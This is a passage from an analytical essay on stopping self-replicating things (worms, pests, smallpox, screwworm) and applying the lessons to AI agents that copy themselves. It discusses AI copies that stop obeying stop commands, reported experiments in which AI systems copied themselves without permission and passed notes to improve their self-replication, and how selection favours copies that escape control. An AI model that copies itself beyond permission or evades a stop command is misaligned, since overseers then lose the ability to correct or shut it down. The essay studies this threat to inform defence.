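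Someone tried the same idea with computers in August 2003. About a week after a worm called Blaster began spreading through a flaw in Windows, another worm, Welchia, began entering machines through the same flaw. Welchia deleted Blaster, tried to install Microsoft's patch, and was set to delete itself in 2004. It patched some computers, but its search for new ones flooded networks with traffic, disrupting check-in at Air Canada and clogging an internal network belonging to the US Navy and Marine Corps. Nobody had tested it on those networks or asked their owners, and its author couldn't correct it after releasing it.

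Giving the program a date to delete itself was a sensible precaution, because an expiry date works without a communication channel to the copies. But it depends on each computer's clock, and Code Red had restarted in 2001 because some clocks were wrong.

Biologists have proposed something similar for gene drives. A gene drive is a genetic change that an animal passes on to nearly all its offspring instead of about half, so it can spread through a wild population even if it doesn't benefit the animals. In 2014 Kevin Esvelt and colleagues at Harvard suggested that if a drive had unwanted effects, scientists could release a second one to overwrite it. The second drive wouldn't restore the original population, because it would leave its own genetic machinery behind. It would also take generations to spread, and it couldn't repair any damage done to other species in the meantime. Later mathematical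 models suggest that the two drives might sometimes persist together, each becoming more common in turn.

A remedy that copies itself is attractive because it can reach places its makers can't. But whoever releases it also needs a way to stop it, and a reliable way to stop things that copy themselves might also stop the original failure, making the remedy unnecessary.

### How to tell whether a channel remains

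Patching and vaccination can work against any replicator if people protect enough of the places it could spread to before the copies arrive. Recall has worked only where people still had a channel to the copies, and such a channel rarely reaches all of them.

A stop command doesn't have to reach every copy at once. If it removes a share s of the copies in every generation before they reproduce, R falls to R(1 − s), so the share needed is again 1 − 1/R. With an R of two, reaching 60 percent of copies each time is enough to shrink the population. But this works only if the copies that miss the command one time are no more likely than others to miss it the next. The PlugX copies on isolated networks miss it every time, so they can go on multiplying.

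The most useful evidence about a new replicator is which copies fail to stop, and why. Its makers could let it copy itself for several generations on a sealed network, send the stop command, and examine any copy that keeps running. If 300 copies all stop, the failure rate is probably below one percent. The makers should then repeat the test with copies that have been offline for a month, or that have moved to a different kind of machine. If the failures seem random, sending the command again will stop most of the remaining copies, but it won't if the failures have a common cause.

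It also matters who can send the command. Only Conficker's creators could send it commands, while PlugX accepted them from anyone who controlled one cheap internet address. It would be safer for the maker to hold the key needed to send commands and for someone else to keep a spare, in case the maker goes out of business or loses interest. Countries would also need to agree in advance on who may use the key. Most of the countries that asked Sekoia about PlugX never cleaned any machines.

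A living replicator usually has no command to test, so the evidence has to be about protection. Molodecky and Sutter want health officials to measure immunity district by district before withdrawing the remaining types of live polio vaccine, because national averages hid the places where outbreaks began in 2016. They also want proof that the programme can end an outbreak within six months of classifying it as persistent.

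Recall and patching could work on some AI agents and not others. If an agent relies on a company's servers to run its model, the company can stop it by refusing to run the model, and the agent can't easily get around that. An agent that carries its own copy of the model can be stopped remotely only if it keeps obeying the command to stop, and copies that stop obeying will outlast those that still obey.

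## What it takes to eradicate a population of copies

Recall and patching usually leave some copies behind, and how much that matters depends on the goal. Containment requires only that nothing cross a boundary, so a laboratory can contain bacteria in a flask without knowing how many there are. Once copies are outside, there is no boundary to check, and eradication requires eliminating every copy, wherever it is.

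In 1990, hunters on Santa Catalina Island, off the coast of California, began reducing the number of feral pigs, and they later tried to remove them all. By October 2001 they had killed 11,855, although a 1980 estimate had put the population at no more than about 2,000. Nearly 300 pigs may still have been left, because the survivors had kept breeding.

### What counts as success

The Dahlem Workshop, a scientific meeting in March 1997, ranked the results a campaign against an infectious disease can achieve. Dowdle (1998) defines them in *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication*.

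| Term | Result | Must the effort continue? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | The disease is down to a locally acceptable level | Yes | Diarrhoeal diseases |
| Elimination of disease | No cases in a defined area | Yes | Tetanus in newborns |
| Elimination of infection | No infections in a defined area | Yes | Measles, polio |
| Eradication | No infections anywhere, permanently | No | Smallpox |
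| Extinction | The agent no longer exists in nature or in any laboratory | No | None |

A company that has removed a worm from all its computers has eliminated it there, but it has to keep patching new machines as long as copies elsewhere are still spreading. It could stop after eradication, when no copies are spreading anywhere. Extinction would also require destroying every stored copy. Smallpox has been eradicated but isn't extinct, because laboratories still hold the virus. Security researchers likewise keep samples of old worms. Most people don't need extinction, because a stored sample does no harm unless someone releases it.

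### A thousand survivors

Suppose a clean-up removes 99.9 percent of a million copies. If the failure is contained, the job is nearly done, since the thousand faulty units left can do only about a thousandth of the harm. If the copies can still reproduce and nothing else has changed, the thousand become 2,000, then 4,000, and reach 1,024,000 after ten doublings. If the environment can hold only a million, growth slows as the population nears that limit. The population is then about half restored in the time ten unslowed doublings would take, and 97 percent restored in the time fifteen would take.

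If the copies double daily, a population of a million recovers about ten days after a sweep that removes 99.9 percent of it. Repeated sweeps can eradicate the copies if they are frequent enough. With a sweep every ten days, the population returns to about a million each time, and the work never ends. With a sweep every seven days, the population grows only 128-fold in between. The first four sweeps leave about 1,000, 128, 16 and two copies, and the fifth probably leaves none. As with a stop command, this works only if no copy can evade every sweep.

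### The conditions for eradicating a pest

Bomford and O'Brien (1995), in *Eradication of Australia's Vertebrate Pests*, set out six conditions for eradication, drawing on campaigns against goats on islands, coypus (large South American rodents) in England, and human diseases. Three are essential. People must remove the animals faster than they multiply, however many or few there are; no animals may come in from outside; and every animal able to breed must be at risk. The fourth, that people can detect the animals when few are left, helps decide whether eradication is better than continuing control. The other two concern costs and politics.

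Removing animals fast enough is hardest near the end, because survivors have more room to breed and are harder to find. On Raoul Island, a New Zealand island of about 29 square kilometres, eradicating the goats took 12 years. As the vegetation grew back, the remaining goats had more to eat and their birth rate doubled. The last five cost $10,000 each to remove, and finding the last one took 1,000 days of hunters' work.

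The logistic equation shows how such a campaign can stall. Each copy's growth rate in it is r(1 − N/K), so if people remove copies at a constant rate h per copy, the population settles at

N = K(1 − h/r)

If the removal rate h is half the maximum growth rate r, the population settles at half its carrying capacity K. If h is 99 percent of r, one percent of K remains, which is 10,000 copies if K is a million. The population falls to zero only if h is at least r. The ecologist Graeme Caughley, whom Bomford and O'Brien quote, called most attempts at elimination "unplanned and undesired exercises in sustained yield harvesting".

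If owners clean their computers without patching them, a worm's surviving copies also have more computers to infect. The last copies can cost as much to find as the last goats. For example, scanning ten million computers at one cent each costs $100,000. That is ten cents per infected computer when a million are infected, but $10,000 when only ten are. By then the worm is doing so little harm that few people will want to pay for another scan.

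Even after a population has been completely eradicated, it can re-enter. Bomford and O'Brien cite 27 "successful" eradications of insects in California, 15 of which were of the same fruit fly species. A program can return from a backup or an old flash drive, or someone can release it again, as happened with Emotet. Keeping a pest out can cost nearly as much as removing it. In one Australian nature reserve, the first round of poisoning foxes cost $18,000, and stopping others from moving in cost about $16,000 every year.

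An eradication can combine methods, so no single one has to work on every breeding animal. On Kapiti Island in New Zealand, a combination of traps, poison and trained dogs put every possum at risk. Eradicating copies of a program might mean sending a stop command to those on the internet and sending technicians to those on isolated networks. Copies in a country that refuses to take part are out of reach even if the technical means to remove them exist.

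Detection is difficult because finding nothing doesn't prove that nothing is there. A search that covers 90 percent of the possible places misses a single survivor one time in ten. Landcare Research's *Start and stop rules in pest eradication* explains that looking everywhere is expensive, so managers normally wait until any survivors have bred enough to be obvious, then repeat the eradication.

Waiting makes detection much easier. A check of one percent of computers would have a 99 percent chance of missing a single copy. After ten doublings there would be 1,024 copies, and the chance of missing them all would be 0.99¹⁰²⁴, or about one in 30,000. Waiting is sensible for rats on an island, because they can't easily leave, but a worm could spread to other networks during those ten doublings. Waiting also doesn't reveal dormant copies. The seeds of tree mallow, a weed on Australian seabird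 islands, can germinate after a century, and an infected disk in a drawer could also outlast any reasonable period of monitoring.

Bomford and O'Brien concluded that people were very unlikely to eradicate any widespread pest from a whole continent with the techniques they had. Eradication attempts have since become more ambitious. *Eradications of vertebrate pests in Australia* (2020) counts at least 1,300 attempts to eradicate vertebrates from islands, describes a trend towards larger areas, and cites the worldwide eradication of rinderpest, a cattle virus. But islands are easier because the sea largely keeps pests from returning, and a computer on the internet has no such protection.

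### Why people could finish off smallpox

Dowdle gives three main signs that people could eradicate a disease: there is an effective way to interrupt its spread, a practical test can detect infections capable of spreading, and the agent depends on humans, with no other vertebrate host and no ability to multiply in the environment.

Smallpox could be eradicated because a vaccine gave long-lasting protection, the virus lived only in people, and nearly everyone who caught it developed a recognisable rash. Health workers could look for people with the rash and vaccinate those around them, so they didn't always have to protect a share of 1 − 1/R of the whole population. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977.

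Few diseases are easy to find. Most people with polio show no paralysis, which is a large part of why its last outbreaks have been so hard to end. Campaigns to eradicate malaria, yellow fever and yaws all failed. In 1993 an international task force that had assessed more than 80 diseases judged only six eradicable.

A worm could be harder to find than smallpox, because its author can design it to leave no visible sign. It may also have the equivalent of an animal host in stored files and forgotten devices. But Dowdle adds that a disease with a second host can still be eradicated if people can treat that host too, and he expects new tools to make it possible to eradicate some diseases that can't be eradicated now. Similarly, a worm that nobody can detect today might be easy to find once researchers know what traffic it sends.

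### How area affects the chance of success

According to *Progress toward environmental weed eradication in New Zealand*, managers often prescribe eradication for weeds but seldom achieve it. California's Department of Food and Agriculture, which has unusually complete records, tried to eradicate 53 infestations of 18 weed species between 1972 and 2000. It counted an infestation as eradicated after finding no plants for three years in a row.

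| Area infested at the start (hectares) | Infestations eradicated | Average hours of work, eradicated | Average hours of work so far, not yet eradicated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.1 | 13 of 15 | 63 | 174 |
| 0.1 to 1 | 3 of 7 | 180 | 277 |
| 1.1 to 100 | 5 of 14 | 1,496 | 1,577 |
| 101 to 1,000 | 3 of 13 | 1,845 | 17,194 |
| Over 1,000 | 0 of 4 | – | 42,751 |

Work was continuing on the other 29 infestations, so they aren't all failures. Still, the state had eradicated nearly three quarters of the infestations of a hectare or less, but less than a third of the larger ones. The three successes above 100 hectares were easier than their size suggests, because crews had to treat less than one hectare in each, although they had to search a much larger area.

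In North and South Carolina, a 45-year campaign against witchweed, a parasite of crops, reduced the infested area from 20,000 square kilometres to 28. The campaign cost over $250 million and had still not eradicated the weed.

For worms and AI agents, the equivalent of area is the number and variety of machines where a copy might be. A hundred copies in one company's data centre may be easier to eradicate than ten copies somewhere among the world's household devices. Responders who act early usually have fewer places to search, which is a reason to act early even when a failure looks too small to justify much expense.

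### When the last copies die out by themselves

Eradication doesn't require finding every copy if R stays below one, because the survivors will eventually die out on their own. If R is 0.5, the lines descended from 1,000 surviving copies would probably all end within about 15 generations.

Survivors can also die out because their number is below a critical size, as with AI agents that succeed only in large groups. Bomford and O'Brien point out that animals may fail to find mates when very few are left. They don't recommend relying on this, because nobody knows the critical size for most pests, and one fertile pair is sometimes enough for the population to recover. An ordinary computer worm can spread from a single copy.

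People deliberately created a critical size for the New World screwworm, a fly whose larvae eat the flesh of living animals. According to Construction Physics' *The Fall and Rise of Screwworm*, a female mates only once in her life, so if she mates with a sterile male, she leaves no offspring. Factories breed huge numbers of flies, sterilise them, and send them out by plane.

A simple model shows why this works so well. Suppose there are N wild males and S sterile ones, equally good at finding mates, and the wild population would multiply by R in each generation if every mating were fertile. The number of wild males in the next generation is

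RN × N/(N + S)

A wild population of N shrinks whenever N is below S/(R − 1), where S is the number of sterile males released each generation and R is the factor by which the population would multiply without them. If R is five and planes release nine million sterile males each generation, a wild population of one million falls to 500,000, then 132,000, 9,500, 50 and none. Goats become harder to hunt as they become rarer, but sterile males become more effective as wild males become rarer, because the ratio of sterile to wild males rises.

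A shortage of sterile flies has the opposite effect. In this example the critical size is 2.25 million wild males. Above that, nine million sterile males are too few to stop the wild population from growing, so they are even less effective in the next generation.

### The return of the screwworm

In 1966, the United States announced that it had eradicated the screwworm. But it confirmed 473 cases in 1971 and nearly 100,000 in 1972, according to KSL's *A billion flies are now in the screwworm fight*. In the Dahlem Workshop's terms, the country had only eliminated the fly, which still lived in Mexico and could come back.

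Over the following decades the campaign pushed the screwworm south through Mexico and Central America. Since the early 2000s, a joint US-Panamanian organisation called COPEG has released millions of sterile flies every week over the Darién Gap, the jungle between Panama and Colombia, because the fly is still common in South America. Ranchers further north depended on someone maintaining this barrier forever, even though they had good reason to think the problem was over.

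The barrier failed around early 2023. Two entomologists interviewed for FactCheck.org's *Democrats' and Republicans' Screwworm Blame Spin* (2026) suspect that the factory-bred strain of fly had stopped working properly. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization also points to illegal livestock trade and gaps in surveillance, according to KEDT's *Screwworm cases surpass 190 in U.S. as November infestations surge* (2026).

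The response was much slower than the fly's spread. A Reuters investigation, *How the US was left exposed to the flesh-eating screwworm* (2026), found that COPEG decided in April 2023 to raise production from 20 million sterile flies a week to 100 million, which took 19 months. Production reached that target in the same month that Mexico confirmed its first cases, and by then officials knew that 100 million was not enough.

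The first US case followed on 3 June 2026. There were 30 cases that month, 14 in July, four in August and three in September. Agriculture secretary Brooke Rollins pointed to the falling numbers as evidence that the response was working. Cases then rose to 36 in October and 104 in the first 29 days of November, for a total of 191. A low count in one season was poor evidence that R had fallen below one for good.

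The outbreak is far larger to the south. By October, Central America and Mexico had reported more than 209,400 cases in animals and 2,850 in people, according to *Flesh-eating screwworm cases surge across U.S. southwest* (Gibbs, 2026). Honduras was still fighting it in early December. Officials had inspected nearly a million animals, and three people had died during the year, according to *Honduras inspecciona casi un millón de animales ante más de 8,500 casos* (Infobae, 2026).

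Mexico and Panama now produce about 150 million sterile flies a week. The 1960s campaign used 500 million, which experts still recommend, and a new factory in Texas isn't due to start production until spring 2027. Cold weather may help until then. In KJZZ's *As New World screwworm spreads, Arizona's weather is playing a role* (2026), Arizona's state veterinarian said two or three days below about 9°C would kill many screwworm flies. His deputy expects their population to explode if they reach Florida or California this winter.

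The earlier campaign kept most of North and Central America free of the screwworm for decades, so the fly's return doesn't mean the campaign was a mistake. But the campaign never met the condition of no re-entry. Because it stopped at the Darién Gap, the two governments had to keep the fly from crossing there for as long as it lived on the other side.

### Permanent suppression

The alternative to eradication is to keep the number of copies low indefinitely. Anthropic recommended preparing for this in its October 2026 report on small AI models that could copy themselves between household devices. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic warns AI could soon self-replicate across everyday smart devices* quotes the report's advice to make systems harder to spread through and to "prepare to deal with a world where they are here to stay". Anthropic expects these models to be hard to shut down because they would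 have no central point to switch off, although their numbers might take days to double.

The advice is reasonable because a replicator of this kind would probably fail most of Bomford and O'Brien's conditions for eradication. Many cheap devices never receive patches, their owners might not notice a copy, and a device that was unplugged during the clean-up could bring the copies back once it was plugged in again.

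The harm each copy can do partly determines whether a small, lasting population is a catastrophe or just an ongoing burden. If harm is proportional to numbers, keeping a population at a thousandth of its potential size prevents 99.9 percent of the harm. Conficker was still on nearly a million machines after six years, but it was mostly a nuisance because its creators had abandoned it. A thousand copies would still be an emergency if any one of them could shut down a hospital or start an epidemic.

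Whether suppression is safe also depends on how quickly people can respond when it lapses. A population of 1,000 that doubles every three days can return to a million in a month. That is manageable if an emergency team can act within a week, but not if it needs 19 months to build up its supplies, as COPEG did. Suppression is therefore safe only with spare capacity, which looks wasteful while suppression is working. Construction Physics argues that the screwworm campaign was so successful that people forgot how bad the problem had been.

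Whether eradication is worth its cost depends on its chance of success and on the discount rate. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, spending $1 million a year forever is equivalent to spending $20 million today. Eradication that ended this spending would be worth up to $20 million if it were certain to work, and up to $10 million if it had an even chance of failure. At a discount rate of 10 percent, both figures halve. Bomford and O'Brien describe a hypothetical campaign that costs $16 a hectare a year for ten years and brings benefits of $8 a hectare a year forever. It can pay for itself within 30 years if people value future benefits as highly as present ones, but not at a discount rate of 10 percent. Dowdle reports that the Dahlem Workshop found no clear answer on whether to discount the future benefits of eradicating a disease.

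A failed attempt at eradication can also be worse than steady control, because it uses up money and public trust and the population soon recovers. So when each copy does little harm and suppression is cheap, suppression is often the better choice, and the failure becomes another maintenance expense. This supports the view that reproducing and contained failures differ only in degree. But a contained failure doesn't commit anyone to paying forever, and suppression stays affordable only if today's measures still work on the copies' descendants.

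## Whether natural selection acts on the copies

A countermeasure that works on today's copies can fail on their descendants if some copies change and the changed ones multiply faster. Bacteria became resistant to antibiotics this way. The drugs killed the susceptible bacteria, and the next generation descended from the survivors.

### What selection requires

In 1970, the American biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection. The members of a population must differ, offspring must tend to inherit the differences, and the differences must affect how many offspring each variant leaves. These conditions don't require genes or living things. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* states that selection acts on "any replicating system in which heritable variants with differing replicative potentials can arise".

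When something makes working copies of itself, the copies inherit its features, but they don't necessarily vary. Every copy of the Morris worm ran the same program. Some copies left far more descendants than others, but only because they had landed on faster or better-connected computers, and they couldn't pass that advantage on.

Living things get their variation from mistakes in copying, as *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics* explains. Computers copy files almost perfectly, so software needs another source of variation, such as an author who releases new versions or a program that rewrites itself.

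Natural selection also requires variation to be inherited. Some computer viruses scramble their code differently each time they copy themselves, which makes them harder to detect. A copy that happens to evade an antivirus program doesn't pass on that advantage, because its own copies are scrambled differently. Similarly, the PlugX copies on isolated networks survived because no command could reach them, but one that spread by flash drive to a connected computer would be as easy to delete as any other.

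### How a small advantage adds up

Suppose one copy in a thousand belongs to a variant that leaves 1.2 copies for every one that an ordinary copy leaves. There is one variant copy for every 999 ordinary ones at the start, and this ratio grows by a factor of 1.2 in each generation. The variant makes up half the population after n generations, where

1.2ⁿ = 999

so n = ln 999 / ln 1.2, or about 38. For the first half of that time the variant would be easy to overlook, because after 19 generations it is still only 3 percent of the population. After another 38 generations, it is 99.9 percent. With a relative growth of 1.02 instead of 1.2, reaching half would take about 349 generations, and with a relative growth of two it would take ten.

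The calculation doesn't depend on whether the population as a whole is growing, so a variant can also take over a shrinking population. Suppose there are a million copies, a thousand of which belong to the variant. People have reduced the reproduction number (R) of the ordinary copies to 0.9, but the variant's R is 1.2 times as high, or 1.08. The total falls for 40 generations, to about 36,500, and people would reasonably think their efforts were working. Then it starts to rise, and after about 90 generations it is back at a million, nearly all of them the variant. For a population to die out, R has to stay below one for every variant in it.

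Most new variants die out before they become common. In the birth-death model, a line founded by a single copy with an R of 1.08 dies out more than nine times in ten. The variant in the example had almost no risk of this because it started with a thousand copies.

### What a clean-up selects

A clean-up can change a population much faster than a small difference in growth can. Suppose that 0.1 percent of a million copies are of a resistant kind. Each clean-up removes 99 percent of the ordinary copies and none of the resistant ones, and then both kinds multiply equally fast until there are a million copies again.

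| Sweep | Resistant share before | Share of all copies removed | Resistant share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 98.9% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 9.1% | 90.0% | 90.9% |
| 3 | 90.9% | 9.0% | 99.9% |

The first sweep appears very successful and the second still appears effective, but the third removes fewer than one copy in ten. Each sweep multiplies the ratio of resistant copies to ordinary ones by 100. A variant with a relative growth of 1.2 would need about 25 generations for the same increase.

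The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels make this a general warning about AI systems that can evolve. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* (2026), a summary of their work by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, any imperfect control over reproduction will select most strongly for traits that help the systems escape it. They conclude that human control must be absolute.

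Imperfect clean-ups do not always produce resistant copies. The smallpox vaccination campaign was far from perfect, but it eradicated the virus rather than leaving a vaccine-resistant one. A clean-up can select only among variants that already exist or appear during it. If no copy has an inheritable way to survive, imperfect sweeps just leave fewer copies, and repeating them often enough can eliminate the rest.

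The more copies have been made, the more likely it is that a resistant variant exists. If each copying has a one-in-a-million chance of producing one, a population that has grown from a single copy to a thousand has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of having produced any. At a million copies the chance is about 63 percent, and at ten million a resistant variant is almost certain to have appeared. Stopping an outbreak early therefore leaves fewer copies to remove and makes it less likely that any of them are resistant.

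Using two methods at once also helps. If one copy in a thousand resists a stop command, one in a thousand resists a patch, and the two kinds of resistance are unrelated, only about one in a million resists both. Using the methods one after the other loses much of this protection, because the copies that survive the first have time to multiply and produce variants that resist the second. Doctors treat tuberculosis with several drugs at once for the same reason.

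Resistance may also slow a copy's reproduction. If resistant copies leave 0.8 copies for every one an ordinary copy leaves, the share of resistant copies returns to its level before a sweep after about 21 generations without another. Waiting that long between sweeps would keep them effective, but it would also give the whole population time to grow back, so it suits permanent suppression better than eradication.

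### Copying molecules and copying programs

In 1967, the American biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues reported an experiment in which molecules evolved in a test tube. They put the RNA of a virus that infects bacteria in a solution with the enzyme that copies it and the building blocks for new copies. After a set time, they moved a small sample to a fresh tube, where copying started again. They gradually shortened the time between transfers so that only the molecules that were copied fastest persisted.

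By the 74th transfer, the RNA had lost 83 percent of its length, including genes the virus needs to infect bacteria, and it could no longer infect anything. In the test tube it didn't have to, because the researchers supplied everything it needed. A shorter molecule takes less time to copy, so molecules that happened to lose a useless stretch had an advantage.

This is partly encouraging, since whatever made a faulty replicator dangerous may be useless for copying and disappear. But a stop mechanism is also useless for copying. Until someone sends the stop command, a variant that has lost the mechanism copies itself at least as well as the others, and afterwards only that variant is left.

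In 1991, the biologist Thomas Ray described a similar result with programs in Tierra, a simulated computer. He put in a single program, 80 instructions long, that did nothing except copy itself. He made the computer flip a few bits at random, both in stored programs and during copying. When the memory filled up, the computer deleted programs, generally starting with the oldest.

Programs of only 45 instructions soon appeared. They had lost the code for copying and ran the copying code of neighbouring programs instead. These parasites multiplied faster than their hosts because they were shorter, but they couldn't multiply without a host nearby, so they became scarce when they had crowded out too many hosts. Hosts that resisted the parasites became more common. Some programs went further and used the parasites' processing time to copy themselves.

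Ray had not written any of these variants, and nobody was choosing which programs survived. But he had supplied the errors and designed an instruction set that could tolerate them, because he expected random changes to ordinary computer code to nearly always break it. As a safeguard, the programs could run only on the simulated computer, so they could not spread to real ones.

Parasites seem to be a common result when copying is inexact. *Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism* describes a more recent computer model in which the copying program can evolve. Mutations keep turning replicators into new parasites by deleting parts of them, and these parasites still resemble the replicators closely enough to get past their defences. Experiments with RNA have produced parasites of this kind, as well as a separate line of parasites that appeared early and kept evolving.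 A large population of faulty copies might therefore carry its own parasites, although in these systems parasites slow down the replicators more often than they wipe them out.

The oral polio vaccine is an example outside the laboratory. The weakened virus makes many mistakes when it copies itself, and the variants that have regained some strength multiply better in the gut and spread more easily. Because the designers of the newer type 2 vaccine couldn't stop the virus from copying itself, they tried to reduce the variation that selection could act on. They altered the virus so that no single mistake would undo the weakening, and changed its copying enzyme to make fewer mistakes.

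### Why computer worms have hardly evolved

Computer worms and viruses have changed a lot since 1988, mostly because people rewrote them. Somebody fixed the way Code Red searched for targets, Conficker's creators added new ways to spread, and Emotet's operators updated it regularly. Successful programs got more attention from their authors, and other criminals copied their methods, so there was a kind of selection. But it depended on people who could lose interest or go to prison, and the programs stopped changing when those people stopped working on them. Conficker, for example, got no better at resisting removal after its creators abandoned it.

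Accidental variants do occur. In the 1990s, Microsoft Word sometimes damaged viruses written in its built-in programming language while copying them, and some of the damaged versions could still spread. These were exceptions, because in most programs a random change either has no effect or stops the program from working.

*Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026), an essay by the philosopher Maarten Boudry, uses malware as the closest comparison for AI systems that reproduce without supervision. Boudry points out that attackers and defenders have been adapting to each other for decades, and that defenders have always caught up long before every computer was infected. The Slammer worm is a partial exception, since it spread faster than defenders could respond among the computers that had the flaw it used. Boudry's conclusion is reasonable for programs that people have to rewrite, but malware's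 history provides little evidence about programs that can produce useful changes themselves, because almost no such programs have existed.

### Error correction and Eigen's limit

Software copies so accurately because computers check each copy for errors. A common method is to calculate a short number, called a checksum, from the whole file before sending it. The receiving computer repeats the calculation and requests another copy if the results differ. With a 32-bit checksum, a randomly damaged file passes about once in four billion times.

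A checksum only detects errors, and a computer needs redundancy to correct them. The simplest method is to store each bit three times and use the majority value. If each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the majority is wrong only about three times in a trillion. A 50-kilobyte program contains 400,000 bits, so about one copy of the program in 800,000 would have any errors. Living cells also check and repair their DNA as they copy it, but most RNA viruses don't check or repair their RNA, which is one reason they evolve so fast.

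Making more errors doesn't always mean evolving faster. In 1971, the German chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how many errors a replicator can make before selection can no longer preserve it. Suppose it consists of L symbols, copying gets each symbol right with probability q, and an intact version leaves σ times as many copies as a damaged one. The chance that a copy has no errors is q^L. If damaged copies almost never turn back into intact ones, the intact version persists only if

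σq^L > 1

For example, a program of 1,000 symbols that copies each symbol with 99.9 percent accuracy has a 37 percent chance of making a perfect copy. If an intact version leaves twice as many copies as a damaged one, σq^L is 0.74 and copying errors eliminate the intact version. If it leaves three times as many, σq^L is 1.1 and it survives. With one error in 10,000 symbols, the chance of a perfect copy rises to 90 percent, and a twofold advantage is more than enough for the intact version to survive.

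Longer replicators have to copy more accurately, because q must be close enough to one for q^L to stay large. A 50-kilobyte program with a twofold advantage would persist only if copying made fewer than two errors per million bits. Ordinary computers make far fewer errors than that, so copying errors won't destroy a worm's program, but they also won't produce many variants for selection to act on. Someone designing a useful replicator could keep errors rare by adding stronger checks, and a defender against a harmful one might try to make errors more frequent. Doctors do this with molnupiravir, an antiviral drug that makes a virus copy itself too inaccurately to keep reproducing.

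Checks for altered copies are weaker against a replicator that can change itself on purpose. A program that rewrites its own instructions can also calculate a new checksum, and every later copy will pass. The maker can add a digital signature that no one else can produce, but a copy that checks its own signature might delete the check. The protection is much stronger if the computers themselves refuse to run unsigned programs, but most computers outside a company's control don't do this.

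### Breeding and going feral

The dispute over whether selection will act on AI started before anyone had seen an AI system spread by itself. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued that competition between companies already meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, because AI systems differ, developers base new ones on old designs, and people use and copy the ones that do best. He expected the winners to be selfish in the biological sense, acting in ways that spread themselves even when this harms people. For example, a company might prefer a cautious system but lose business to a rival whose system worked faster with less supervision.

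Boudry and another philosopher, Simon Friederich, replied in *The Selfish Machine* (2024) that this kind of selection resembles the domestication of animals. They accept that it fits the minimal definition of natural selection, but argue that evolution becomes less Darwinian the more intelligent planners direct it, and that people can select AI systems for obedience. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* gives Boudry's test for domestication, which is whether people control an animal's reproduction. People control the breeding of dogs, and for generations they have bred from the ones that didn't attack anyone. House cats are only partly domesticated, since most roam unsupervised. An animal that escapes and breeds without human control is feral, and Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that feral AI could be a grave danger.

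In April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry published *Evolvable AI* in PNAS. Its abstract distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment and people gradually lose control. They say that selfish replication in ecosystem scenarios reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems, and give Tierra as one example. They think some methods of AI development are moving towards an ecosystem, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which programs that write code produce modified versions of themselves.

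They also doubt that breeding is as safe as it sounds. Farmers chose cattle for milk and corn for large cobs, and neither trait made the cattle or corn harder to control. Developers choose AI systems for their ability to reason, which could also help the systems avoid control. Even if a company selects for obedience, others may later select the same systems for holding people's attention or for breaking into computers.

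Boudry's answer to the first example is convincing. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps programs that score well on coding tests, and people choose the tests. None of its programs has to survive without human help. He also argues that selection by many breeders with different tastes isn't natural selection. Thousands of people have bred dogs for different purposes and produced many kinds of dog. A criminal who breeds an AI system for hacking can do a lot of harm, but the system still serves the criminal's purpose.

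Boudry's comparison with chess computers is weaker. He says they have become far better than any human player and no harder to control, but a chess program only has to choose a move. Customers want AI agents that get round obstacles, find their own tools and work for days without help, and the same abilities would help an escaped copy survive a clean-up. Boudry is right that ability alone doesn't supply a motive to escape, but a motive may not matter much for a malfunctioning replicator, since the Morris worm spread without one.

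In July 2026, PNAS published a shorter version of Boudry's essay alongside a response, *Reply to Boudry*, in which Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) rely partly on precaution. They think that when experts disagree and the possible outcomes include the collapse of society, regulators should prepare for the worst outcome in the range of expert opinion. They add that breeders can judge a complex AI system only by its behaviour, and so may miss a rare but catastrophic failure. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without permission. They say this isn't yet evolution, but it would allow a move from breeding to an ecosystem.

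In *What Does AI Want?* (2026), Boudry denies that current language models deceive people in the biological sense, because whether a model's deception succeeds has no effect on how many copies of it there will be. He also objects that precaution can do harm, and blames it for delaying useful crops, nuclear power and vaccines. Yet he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents into the wild.

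Both sides expect natural selection to act once copies spread without anyone's permission, if the copies vary, because no breeder is then in charge. This is the case that matters most for a reproducing failure. The two sides disagree about how close today's AI is to that point and what would follow. Boudry thinks evolving AI would probably lead to a long contest with no winner, since parasites rarely kill off all their hosts and predators rarely eat all their prey.

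Boudry thinks blind selection would need thousands of generations to produce a drive for self-preservation or dominance, and in the later essay he writes of millions. At one generation a day, a thousand generations would take under three years and a million would take more than 2,700, a range too wide to be very reassuring. Resistance to one method of removal takes far less time to evolve, because a population that already contains a few resistant copies can become mostly resistant in two sweeps.

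Selection may also make the copies less harmful. If harm draws attention, as it did with the Morris worm, and attention leads to removal, less harmful copies leave more descendants. They would also be harder to eradicate, because they attract less attention.

### Notes passed from one model to the next

In October 2026, Anthropic's Zhou and Freeman reported a test in which AI models inherited notes separate from their own program. An instance of a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, tried to set up a working AI model on a device and then left notes for the next instance. The notes described which strategies had worked and which had failed, according to the Russian technology site ixbt.com in *Anthropic предупреждает* (2026). Digital Trends reports that the success rate rose from 45 percent to 84 percent by the fifth generation. The 84 percent is the best result rather than the typical one. Centrum.cz's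 *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* gives the improved rate as 61 to 84 percent.

Digital Trends compares this to the theory of the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who thought animals pass on what they acquire during their lives. The comparison is fair, but inherited learning alone isn't selection. Each instance could leave notes for the next, and each could do better than the last without any competition. Selection requires several sets of notes in the same population, with the better sets leading to more copies. The improvement in the test came from what each instance wrote down, whereas selection would change which notes were common.

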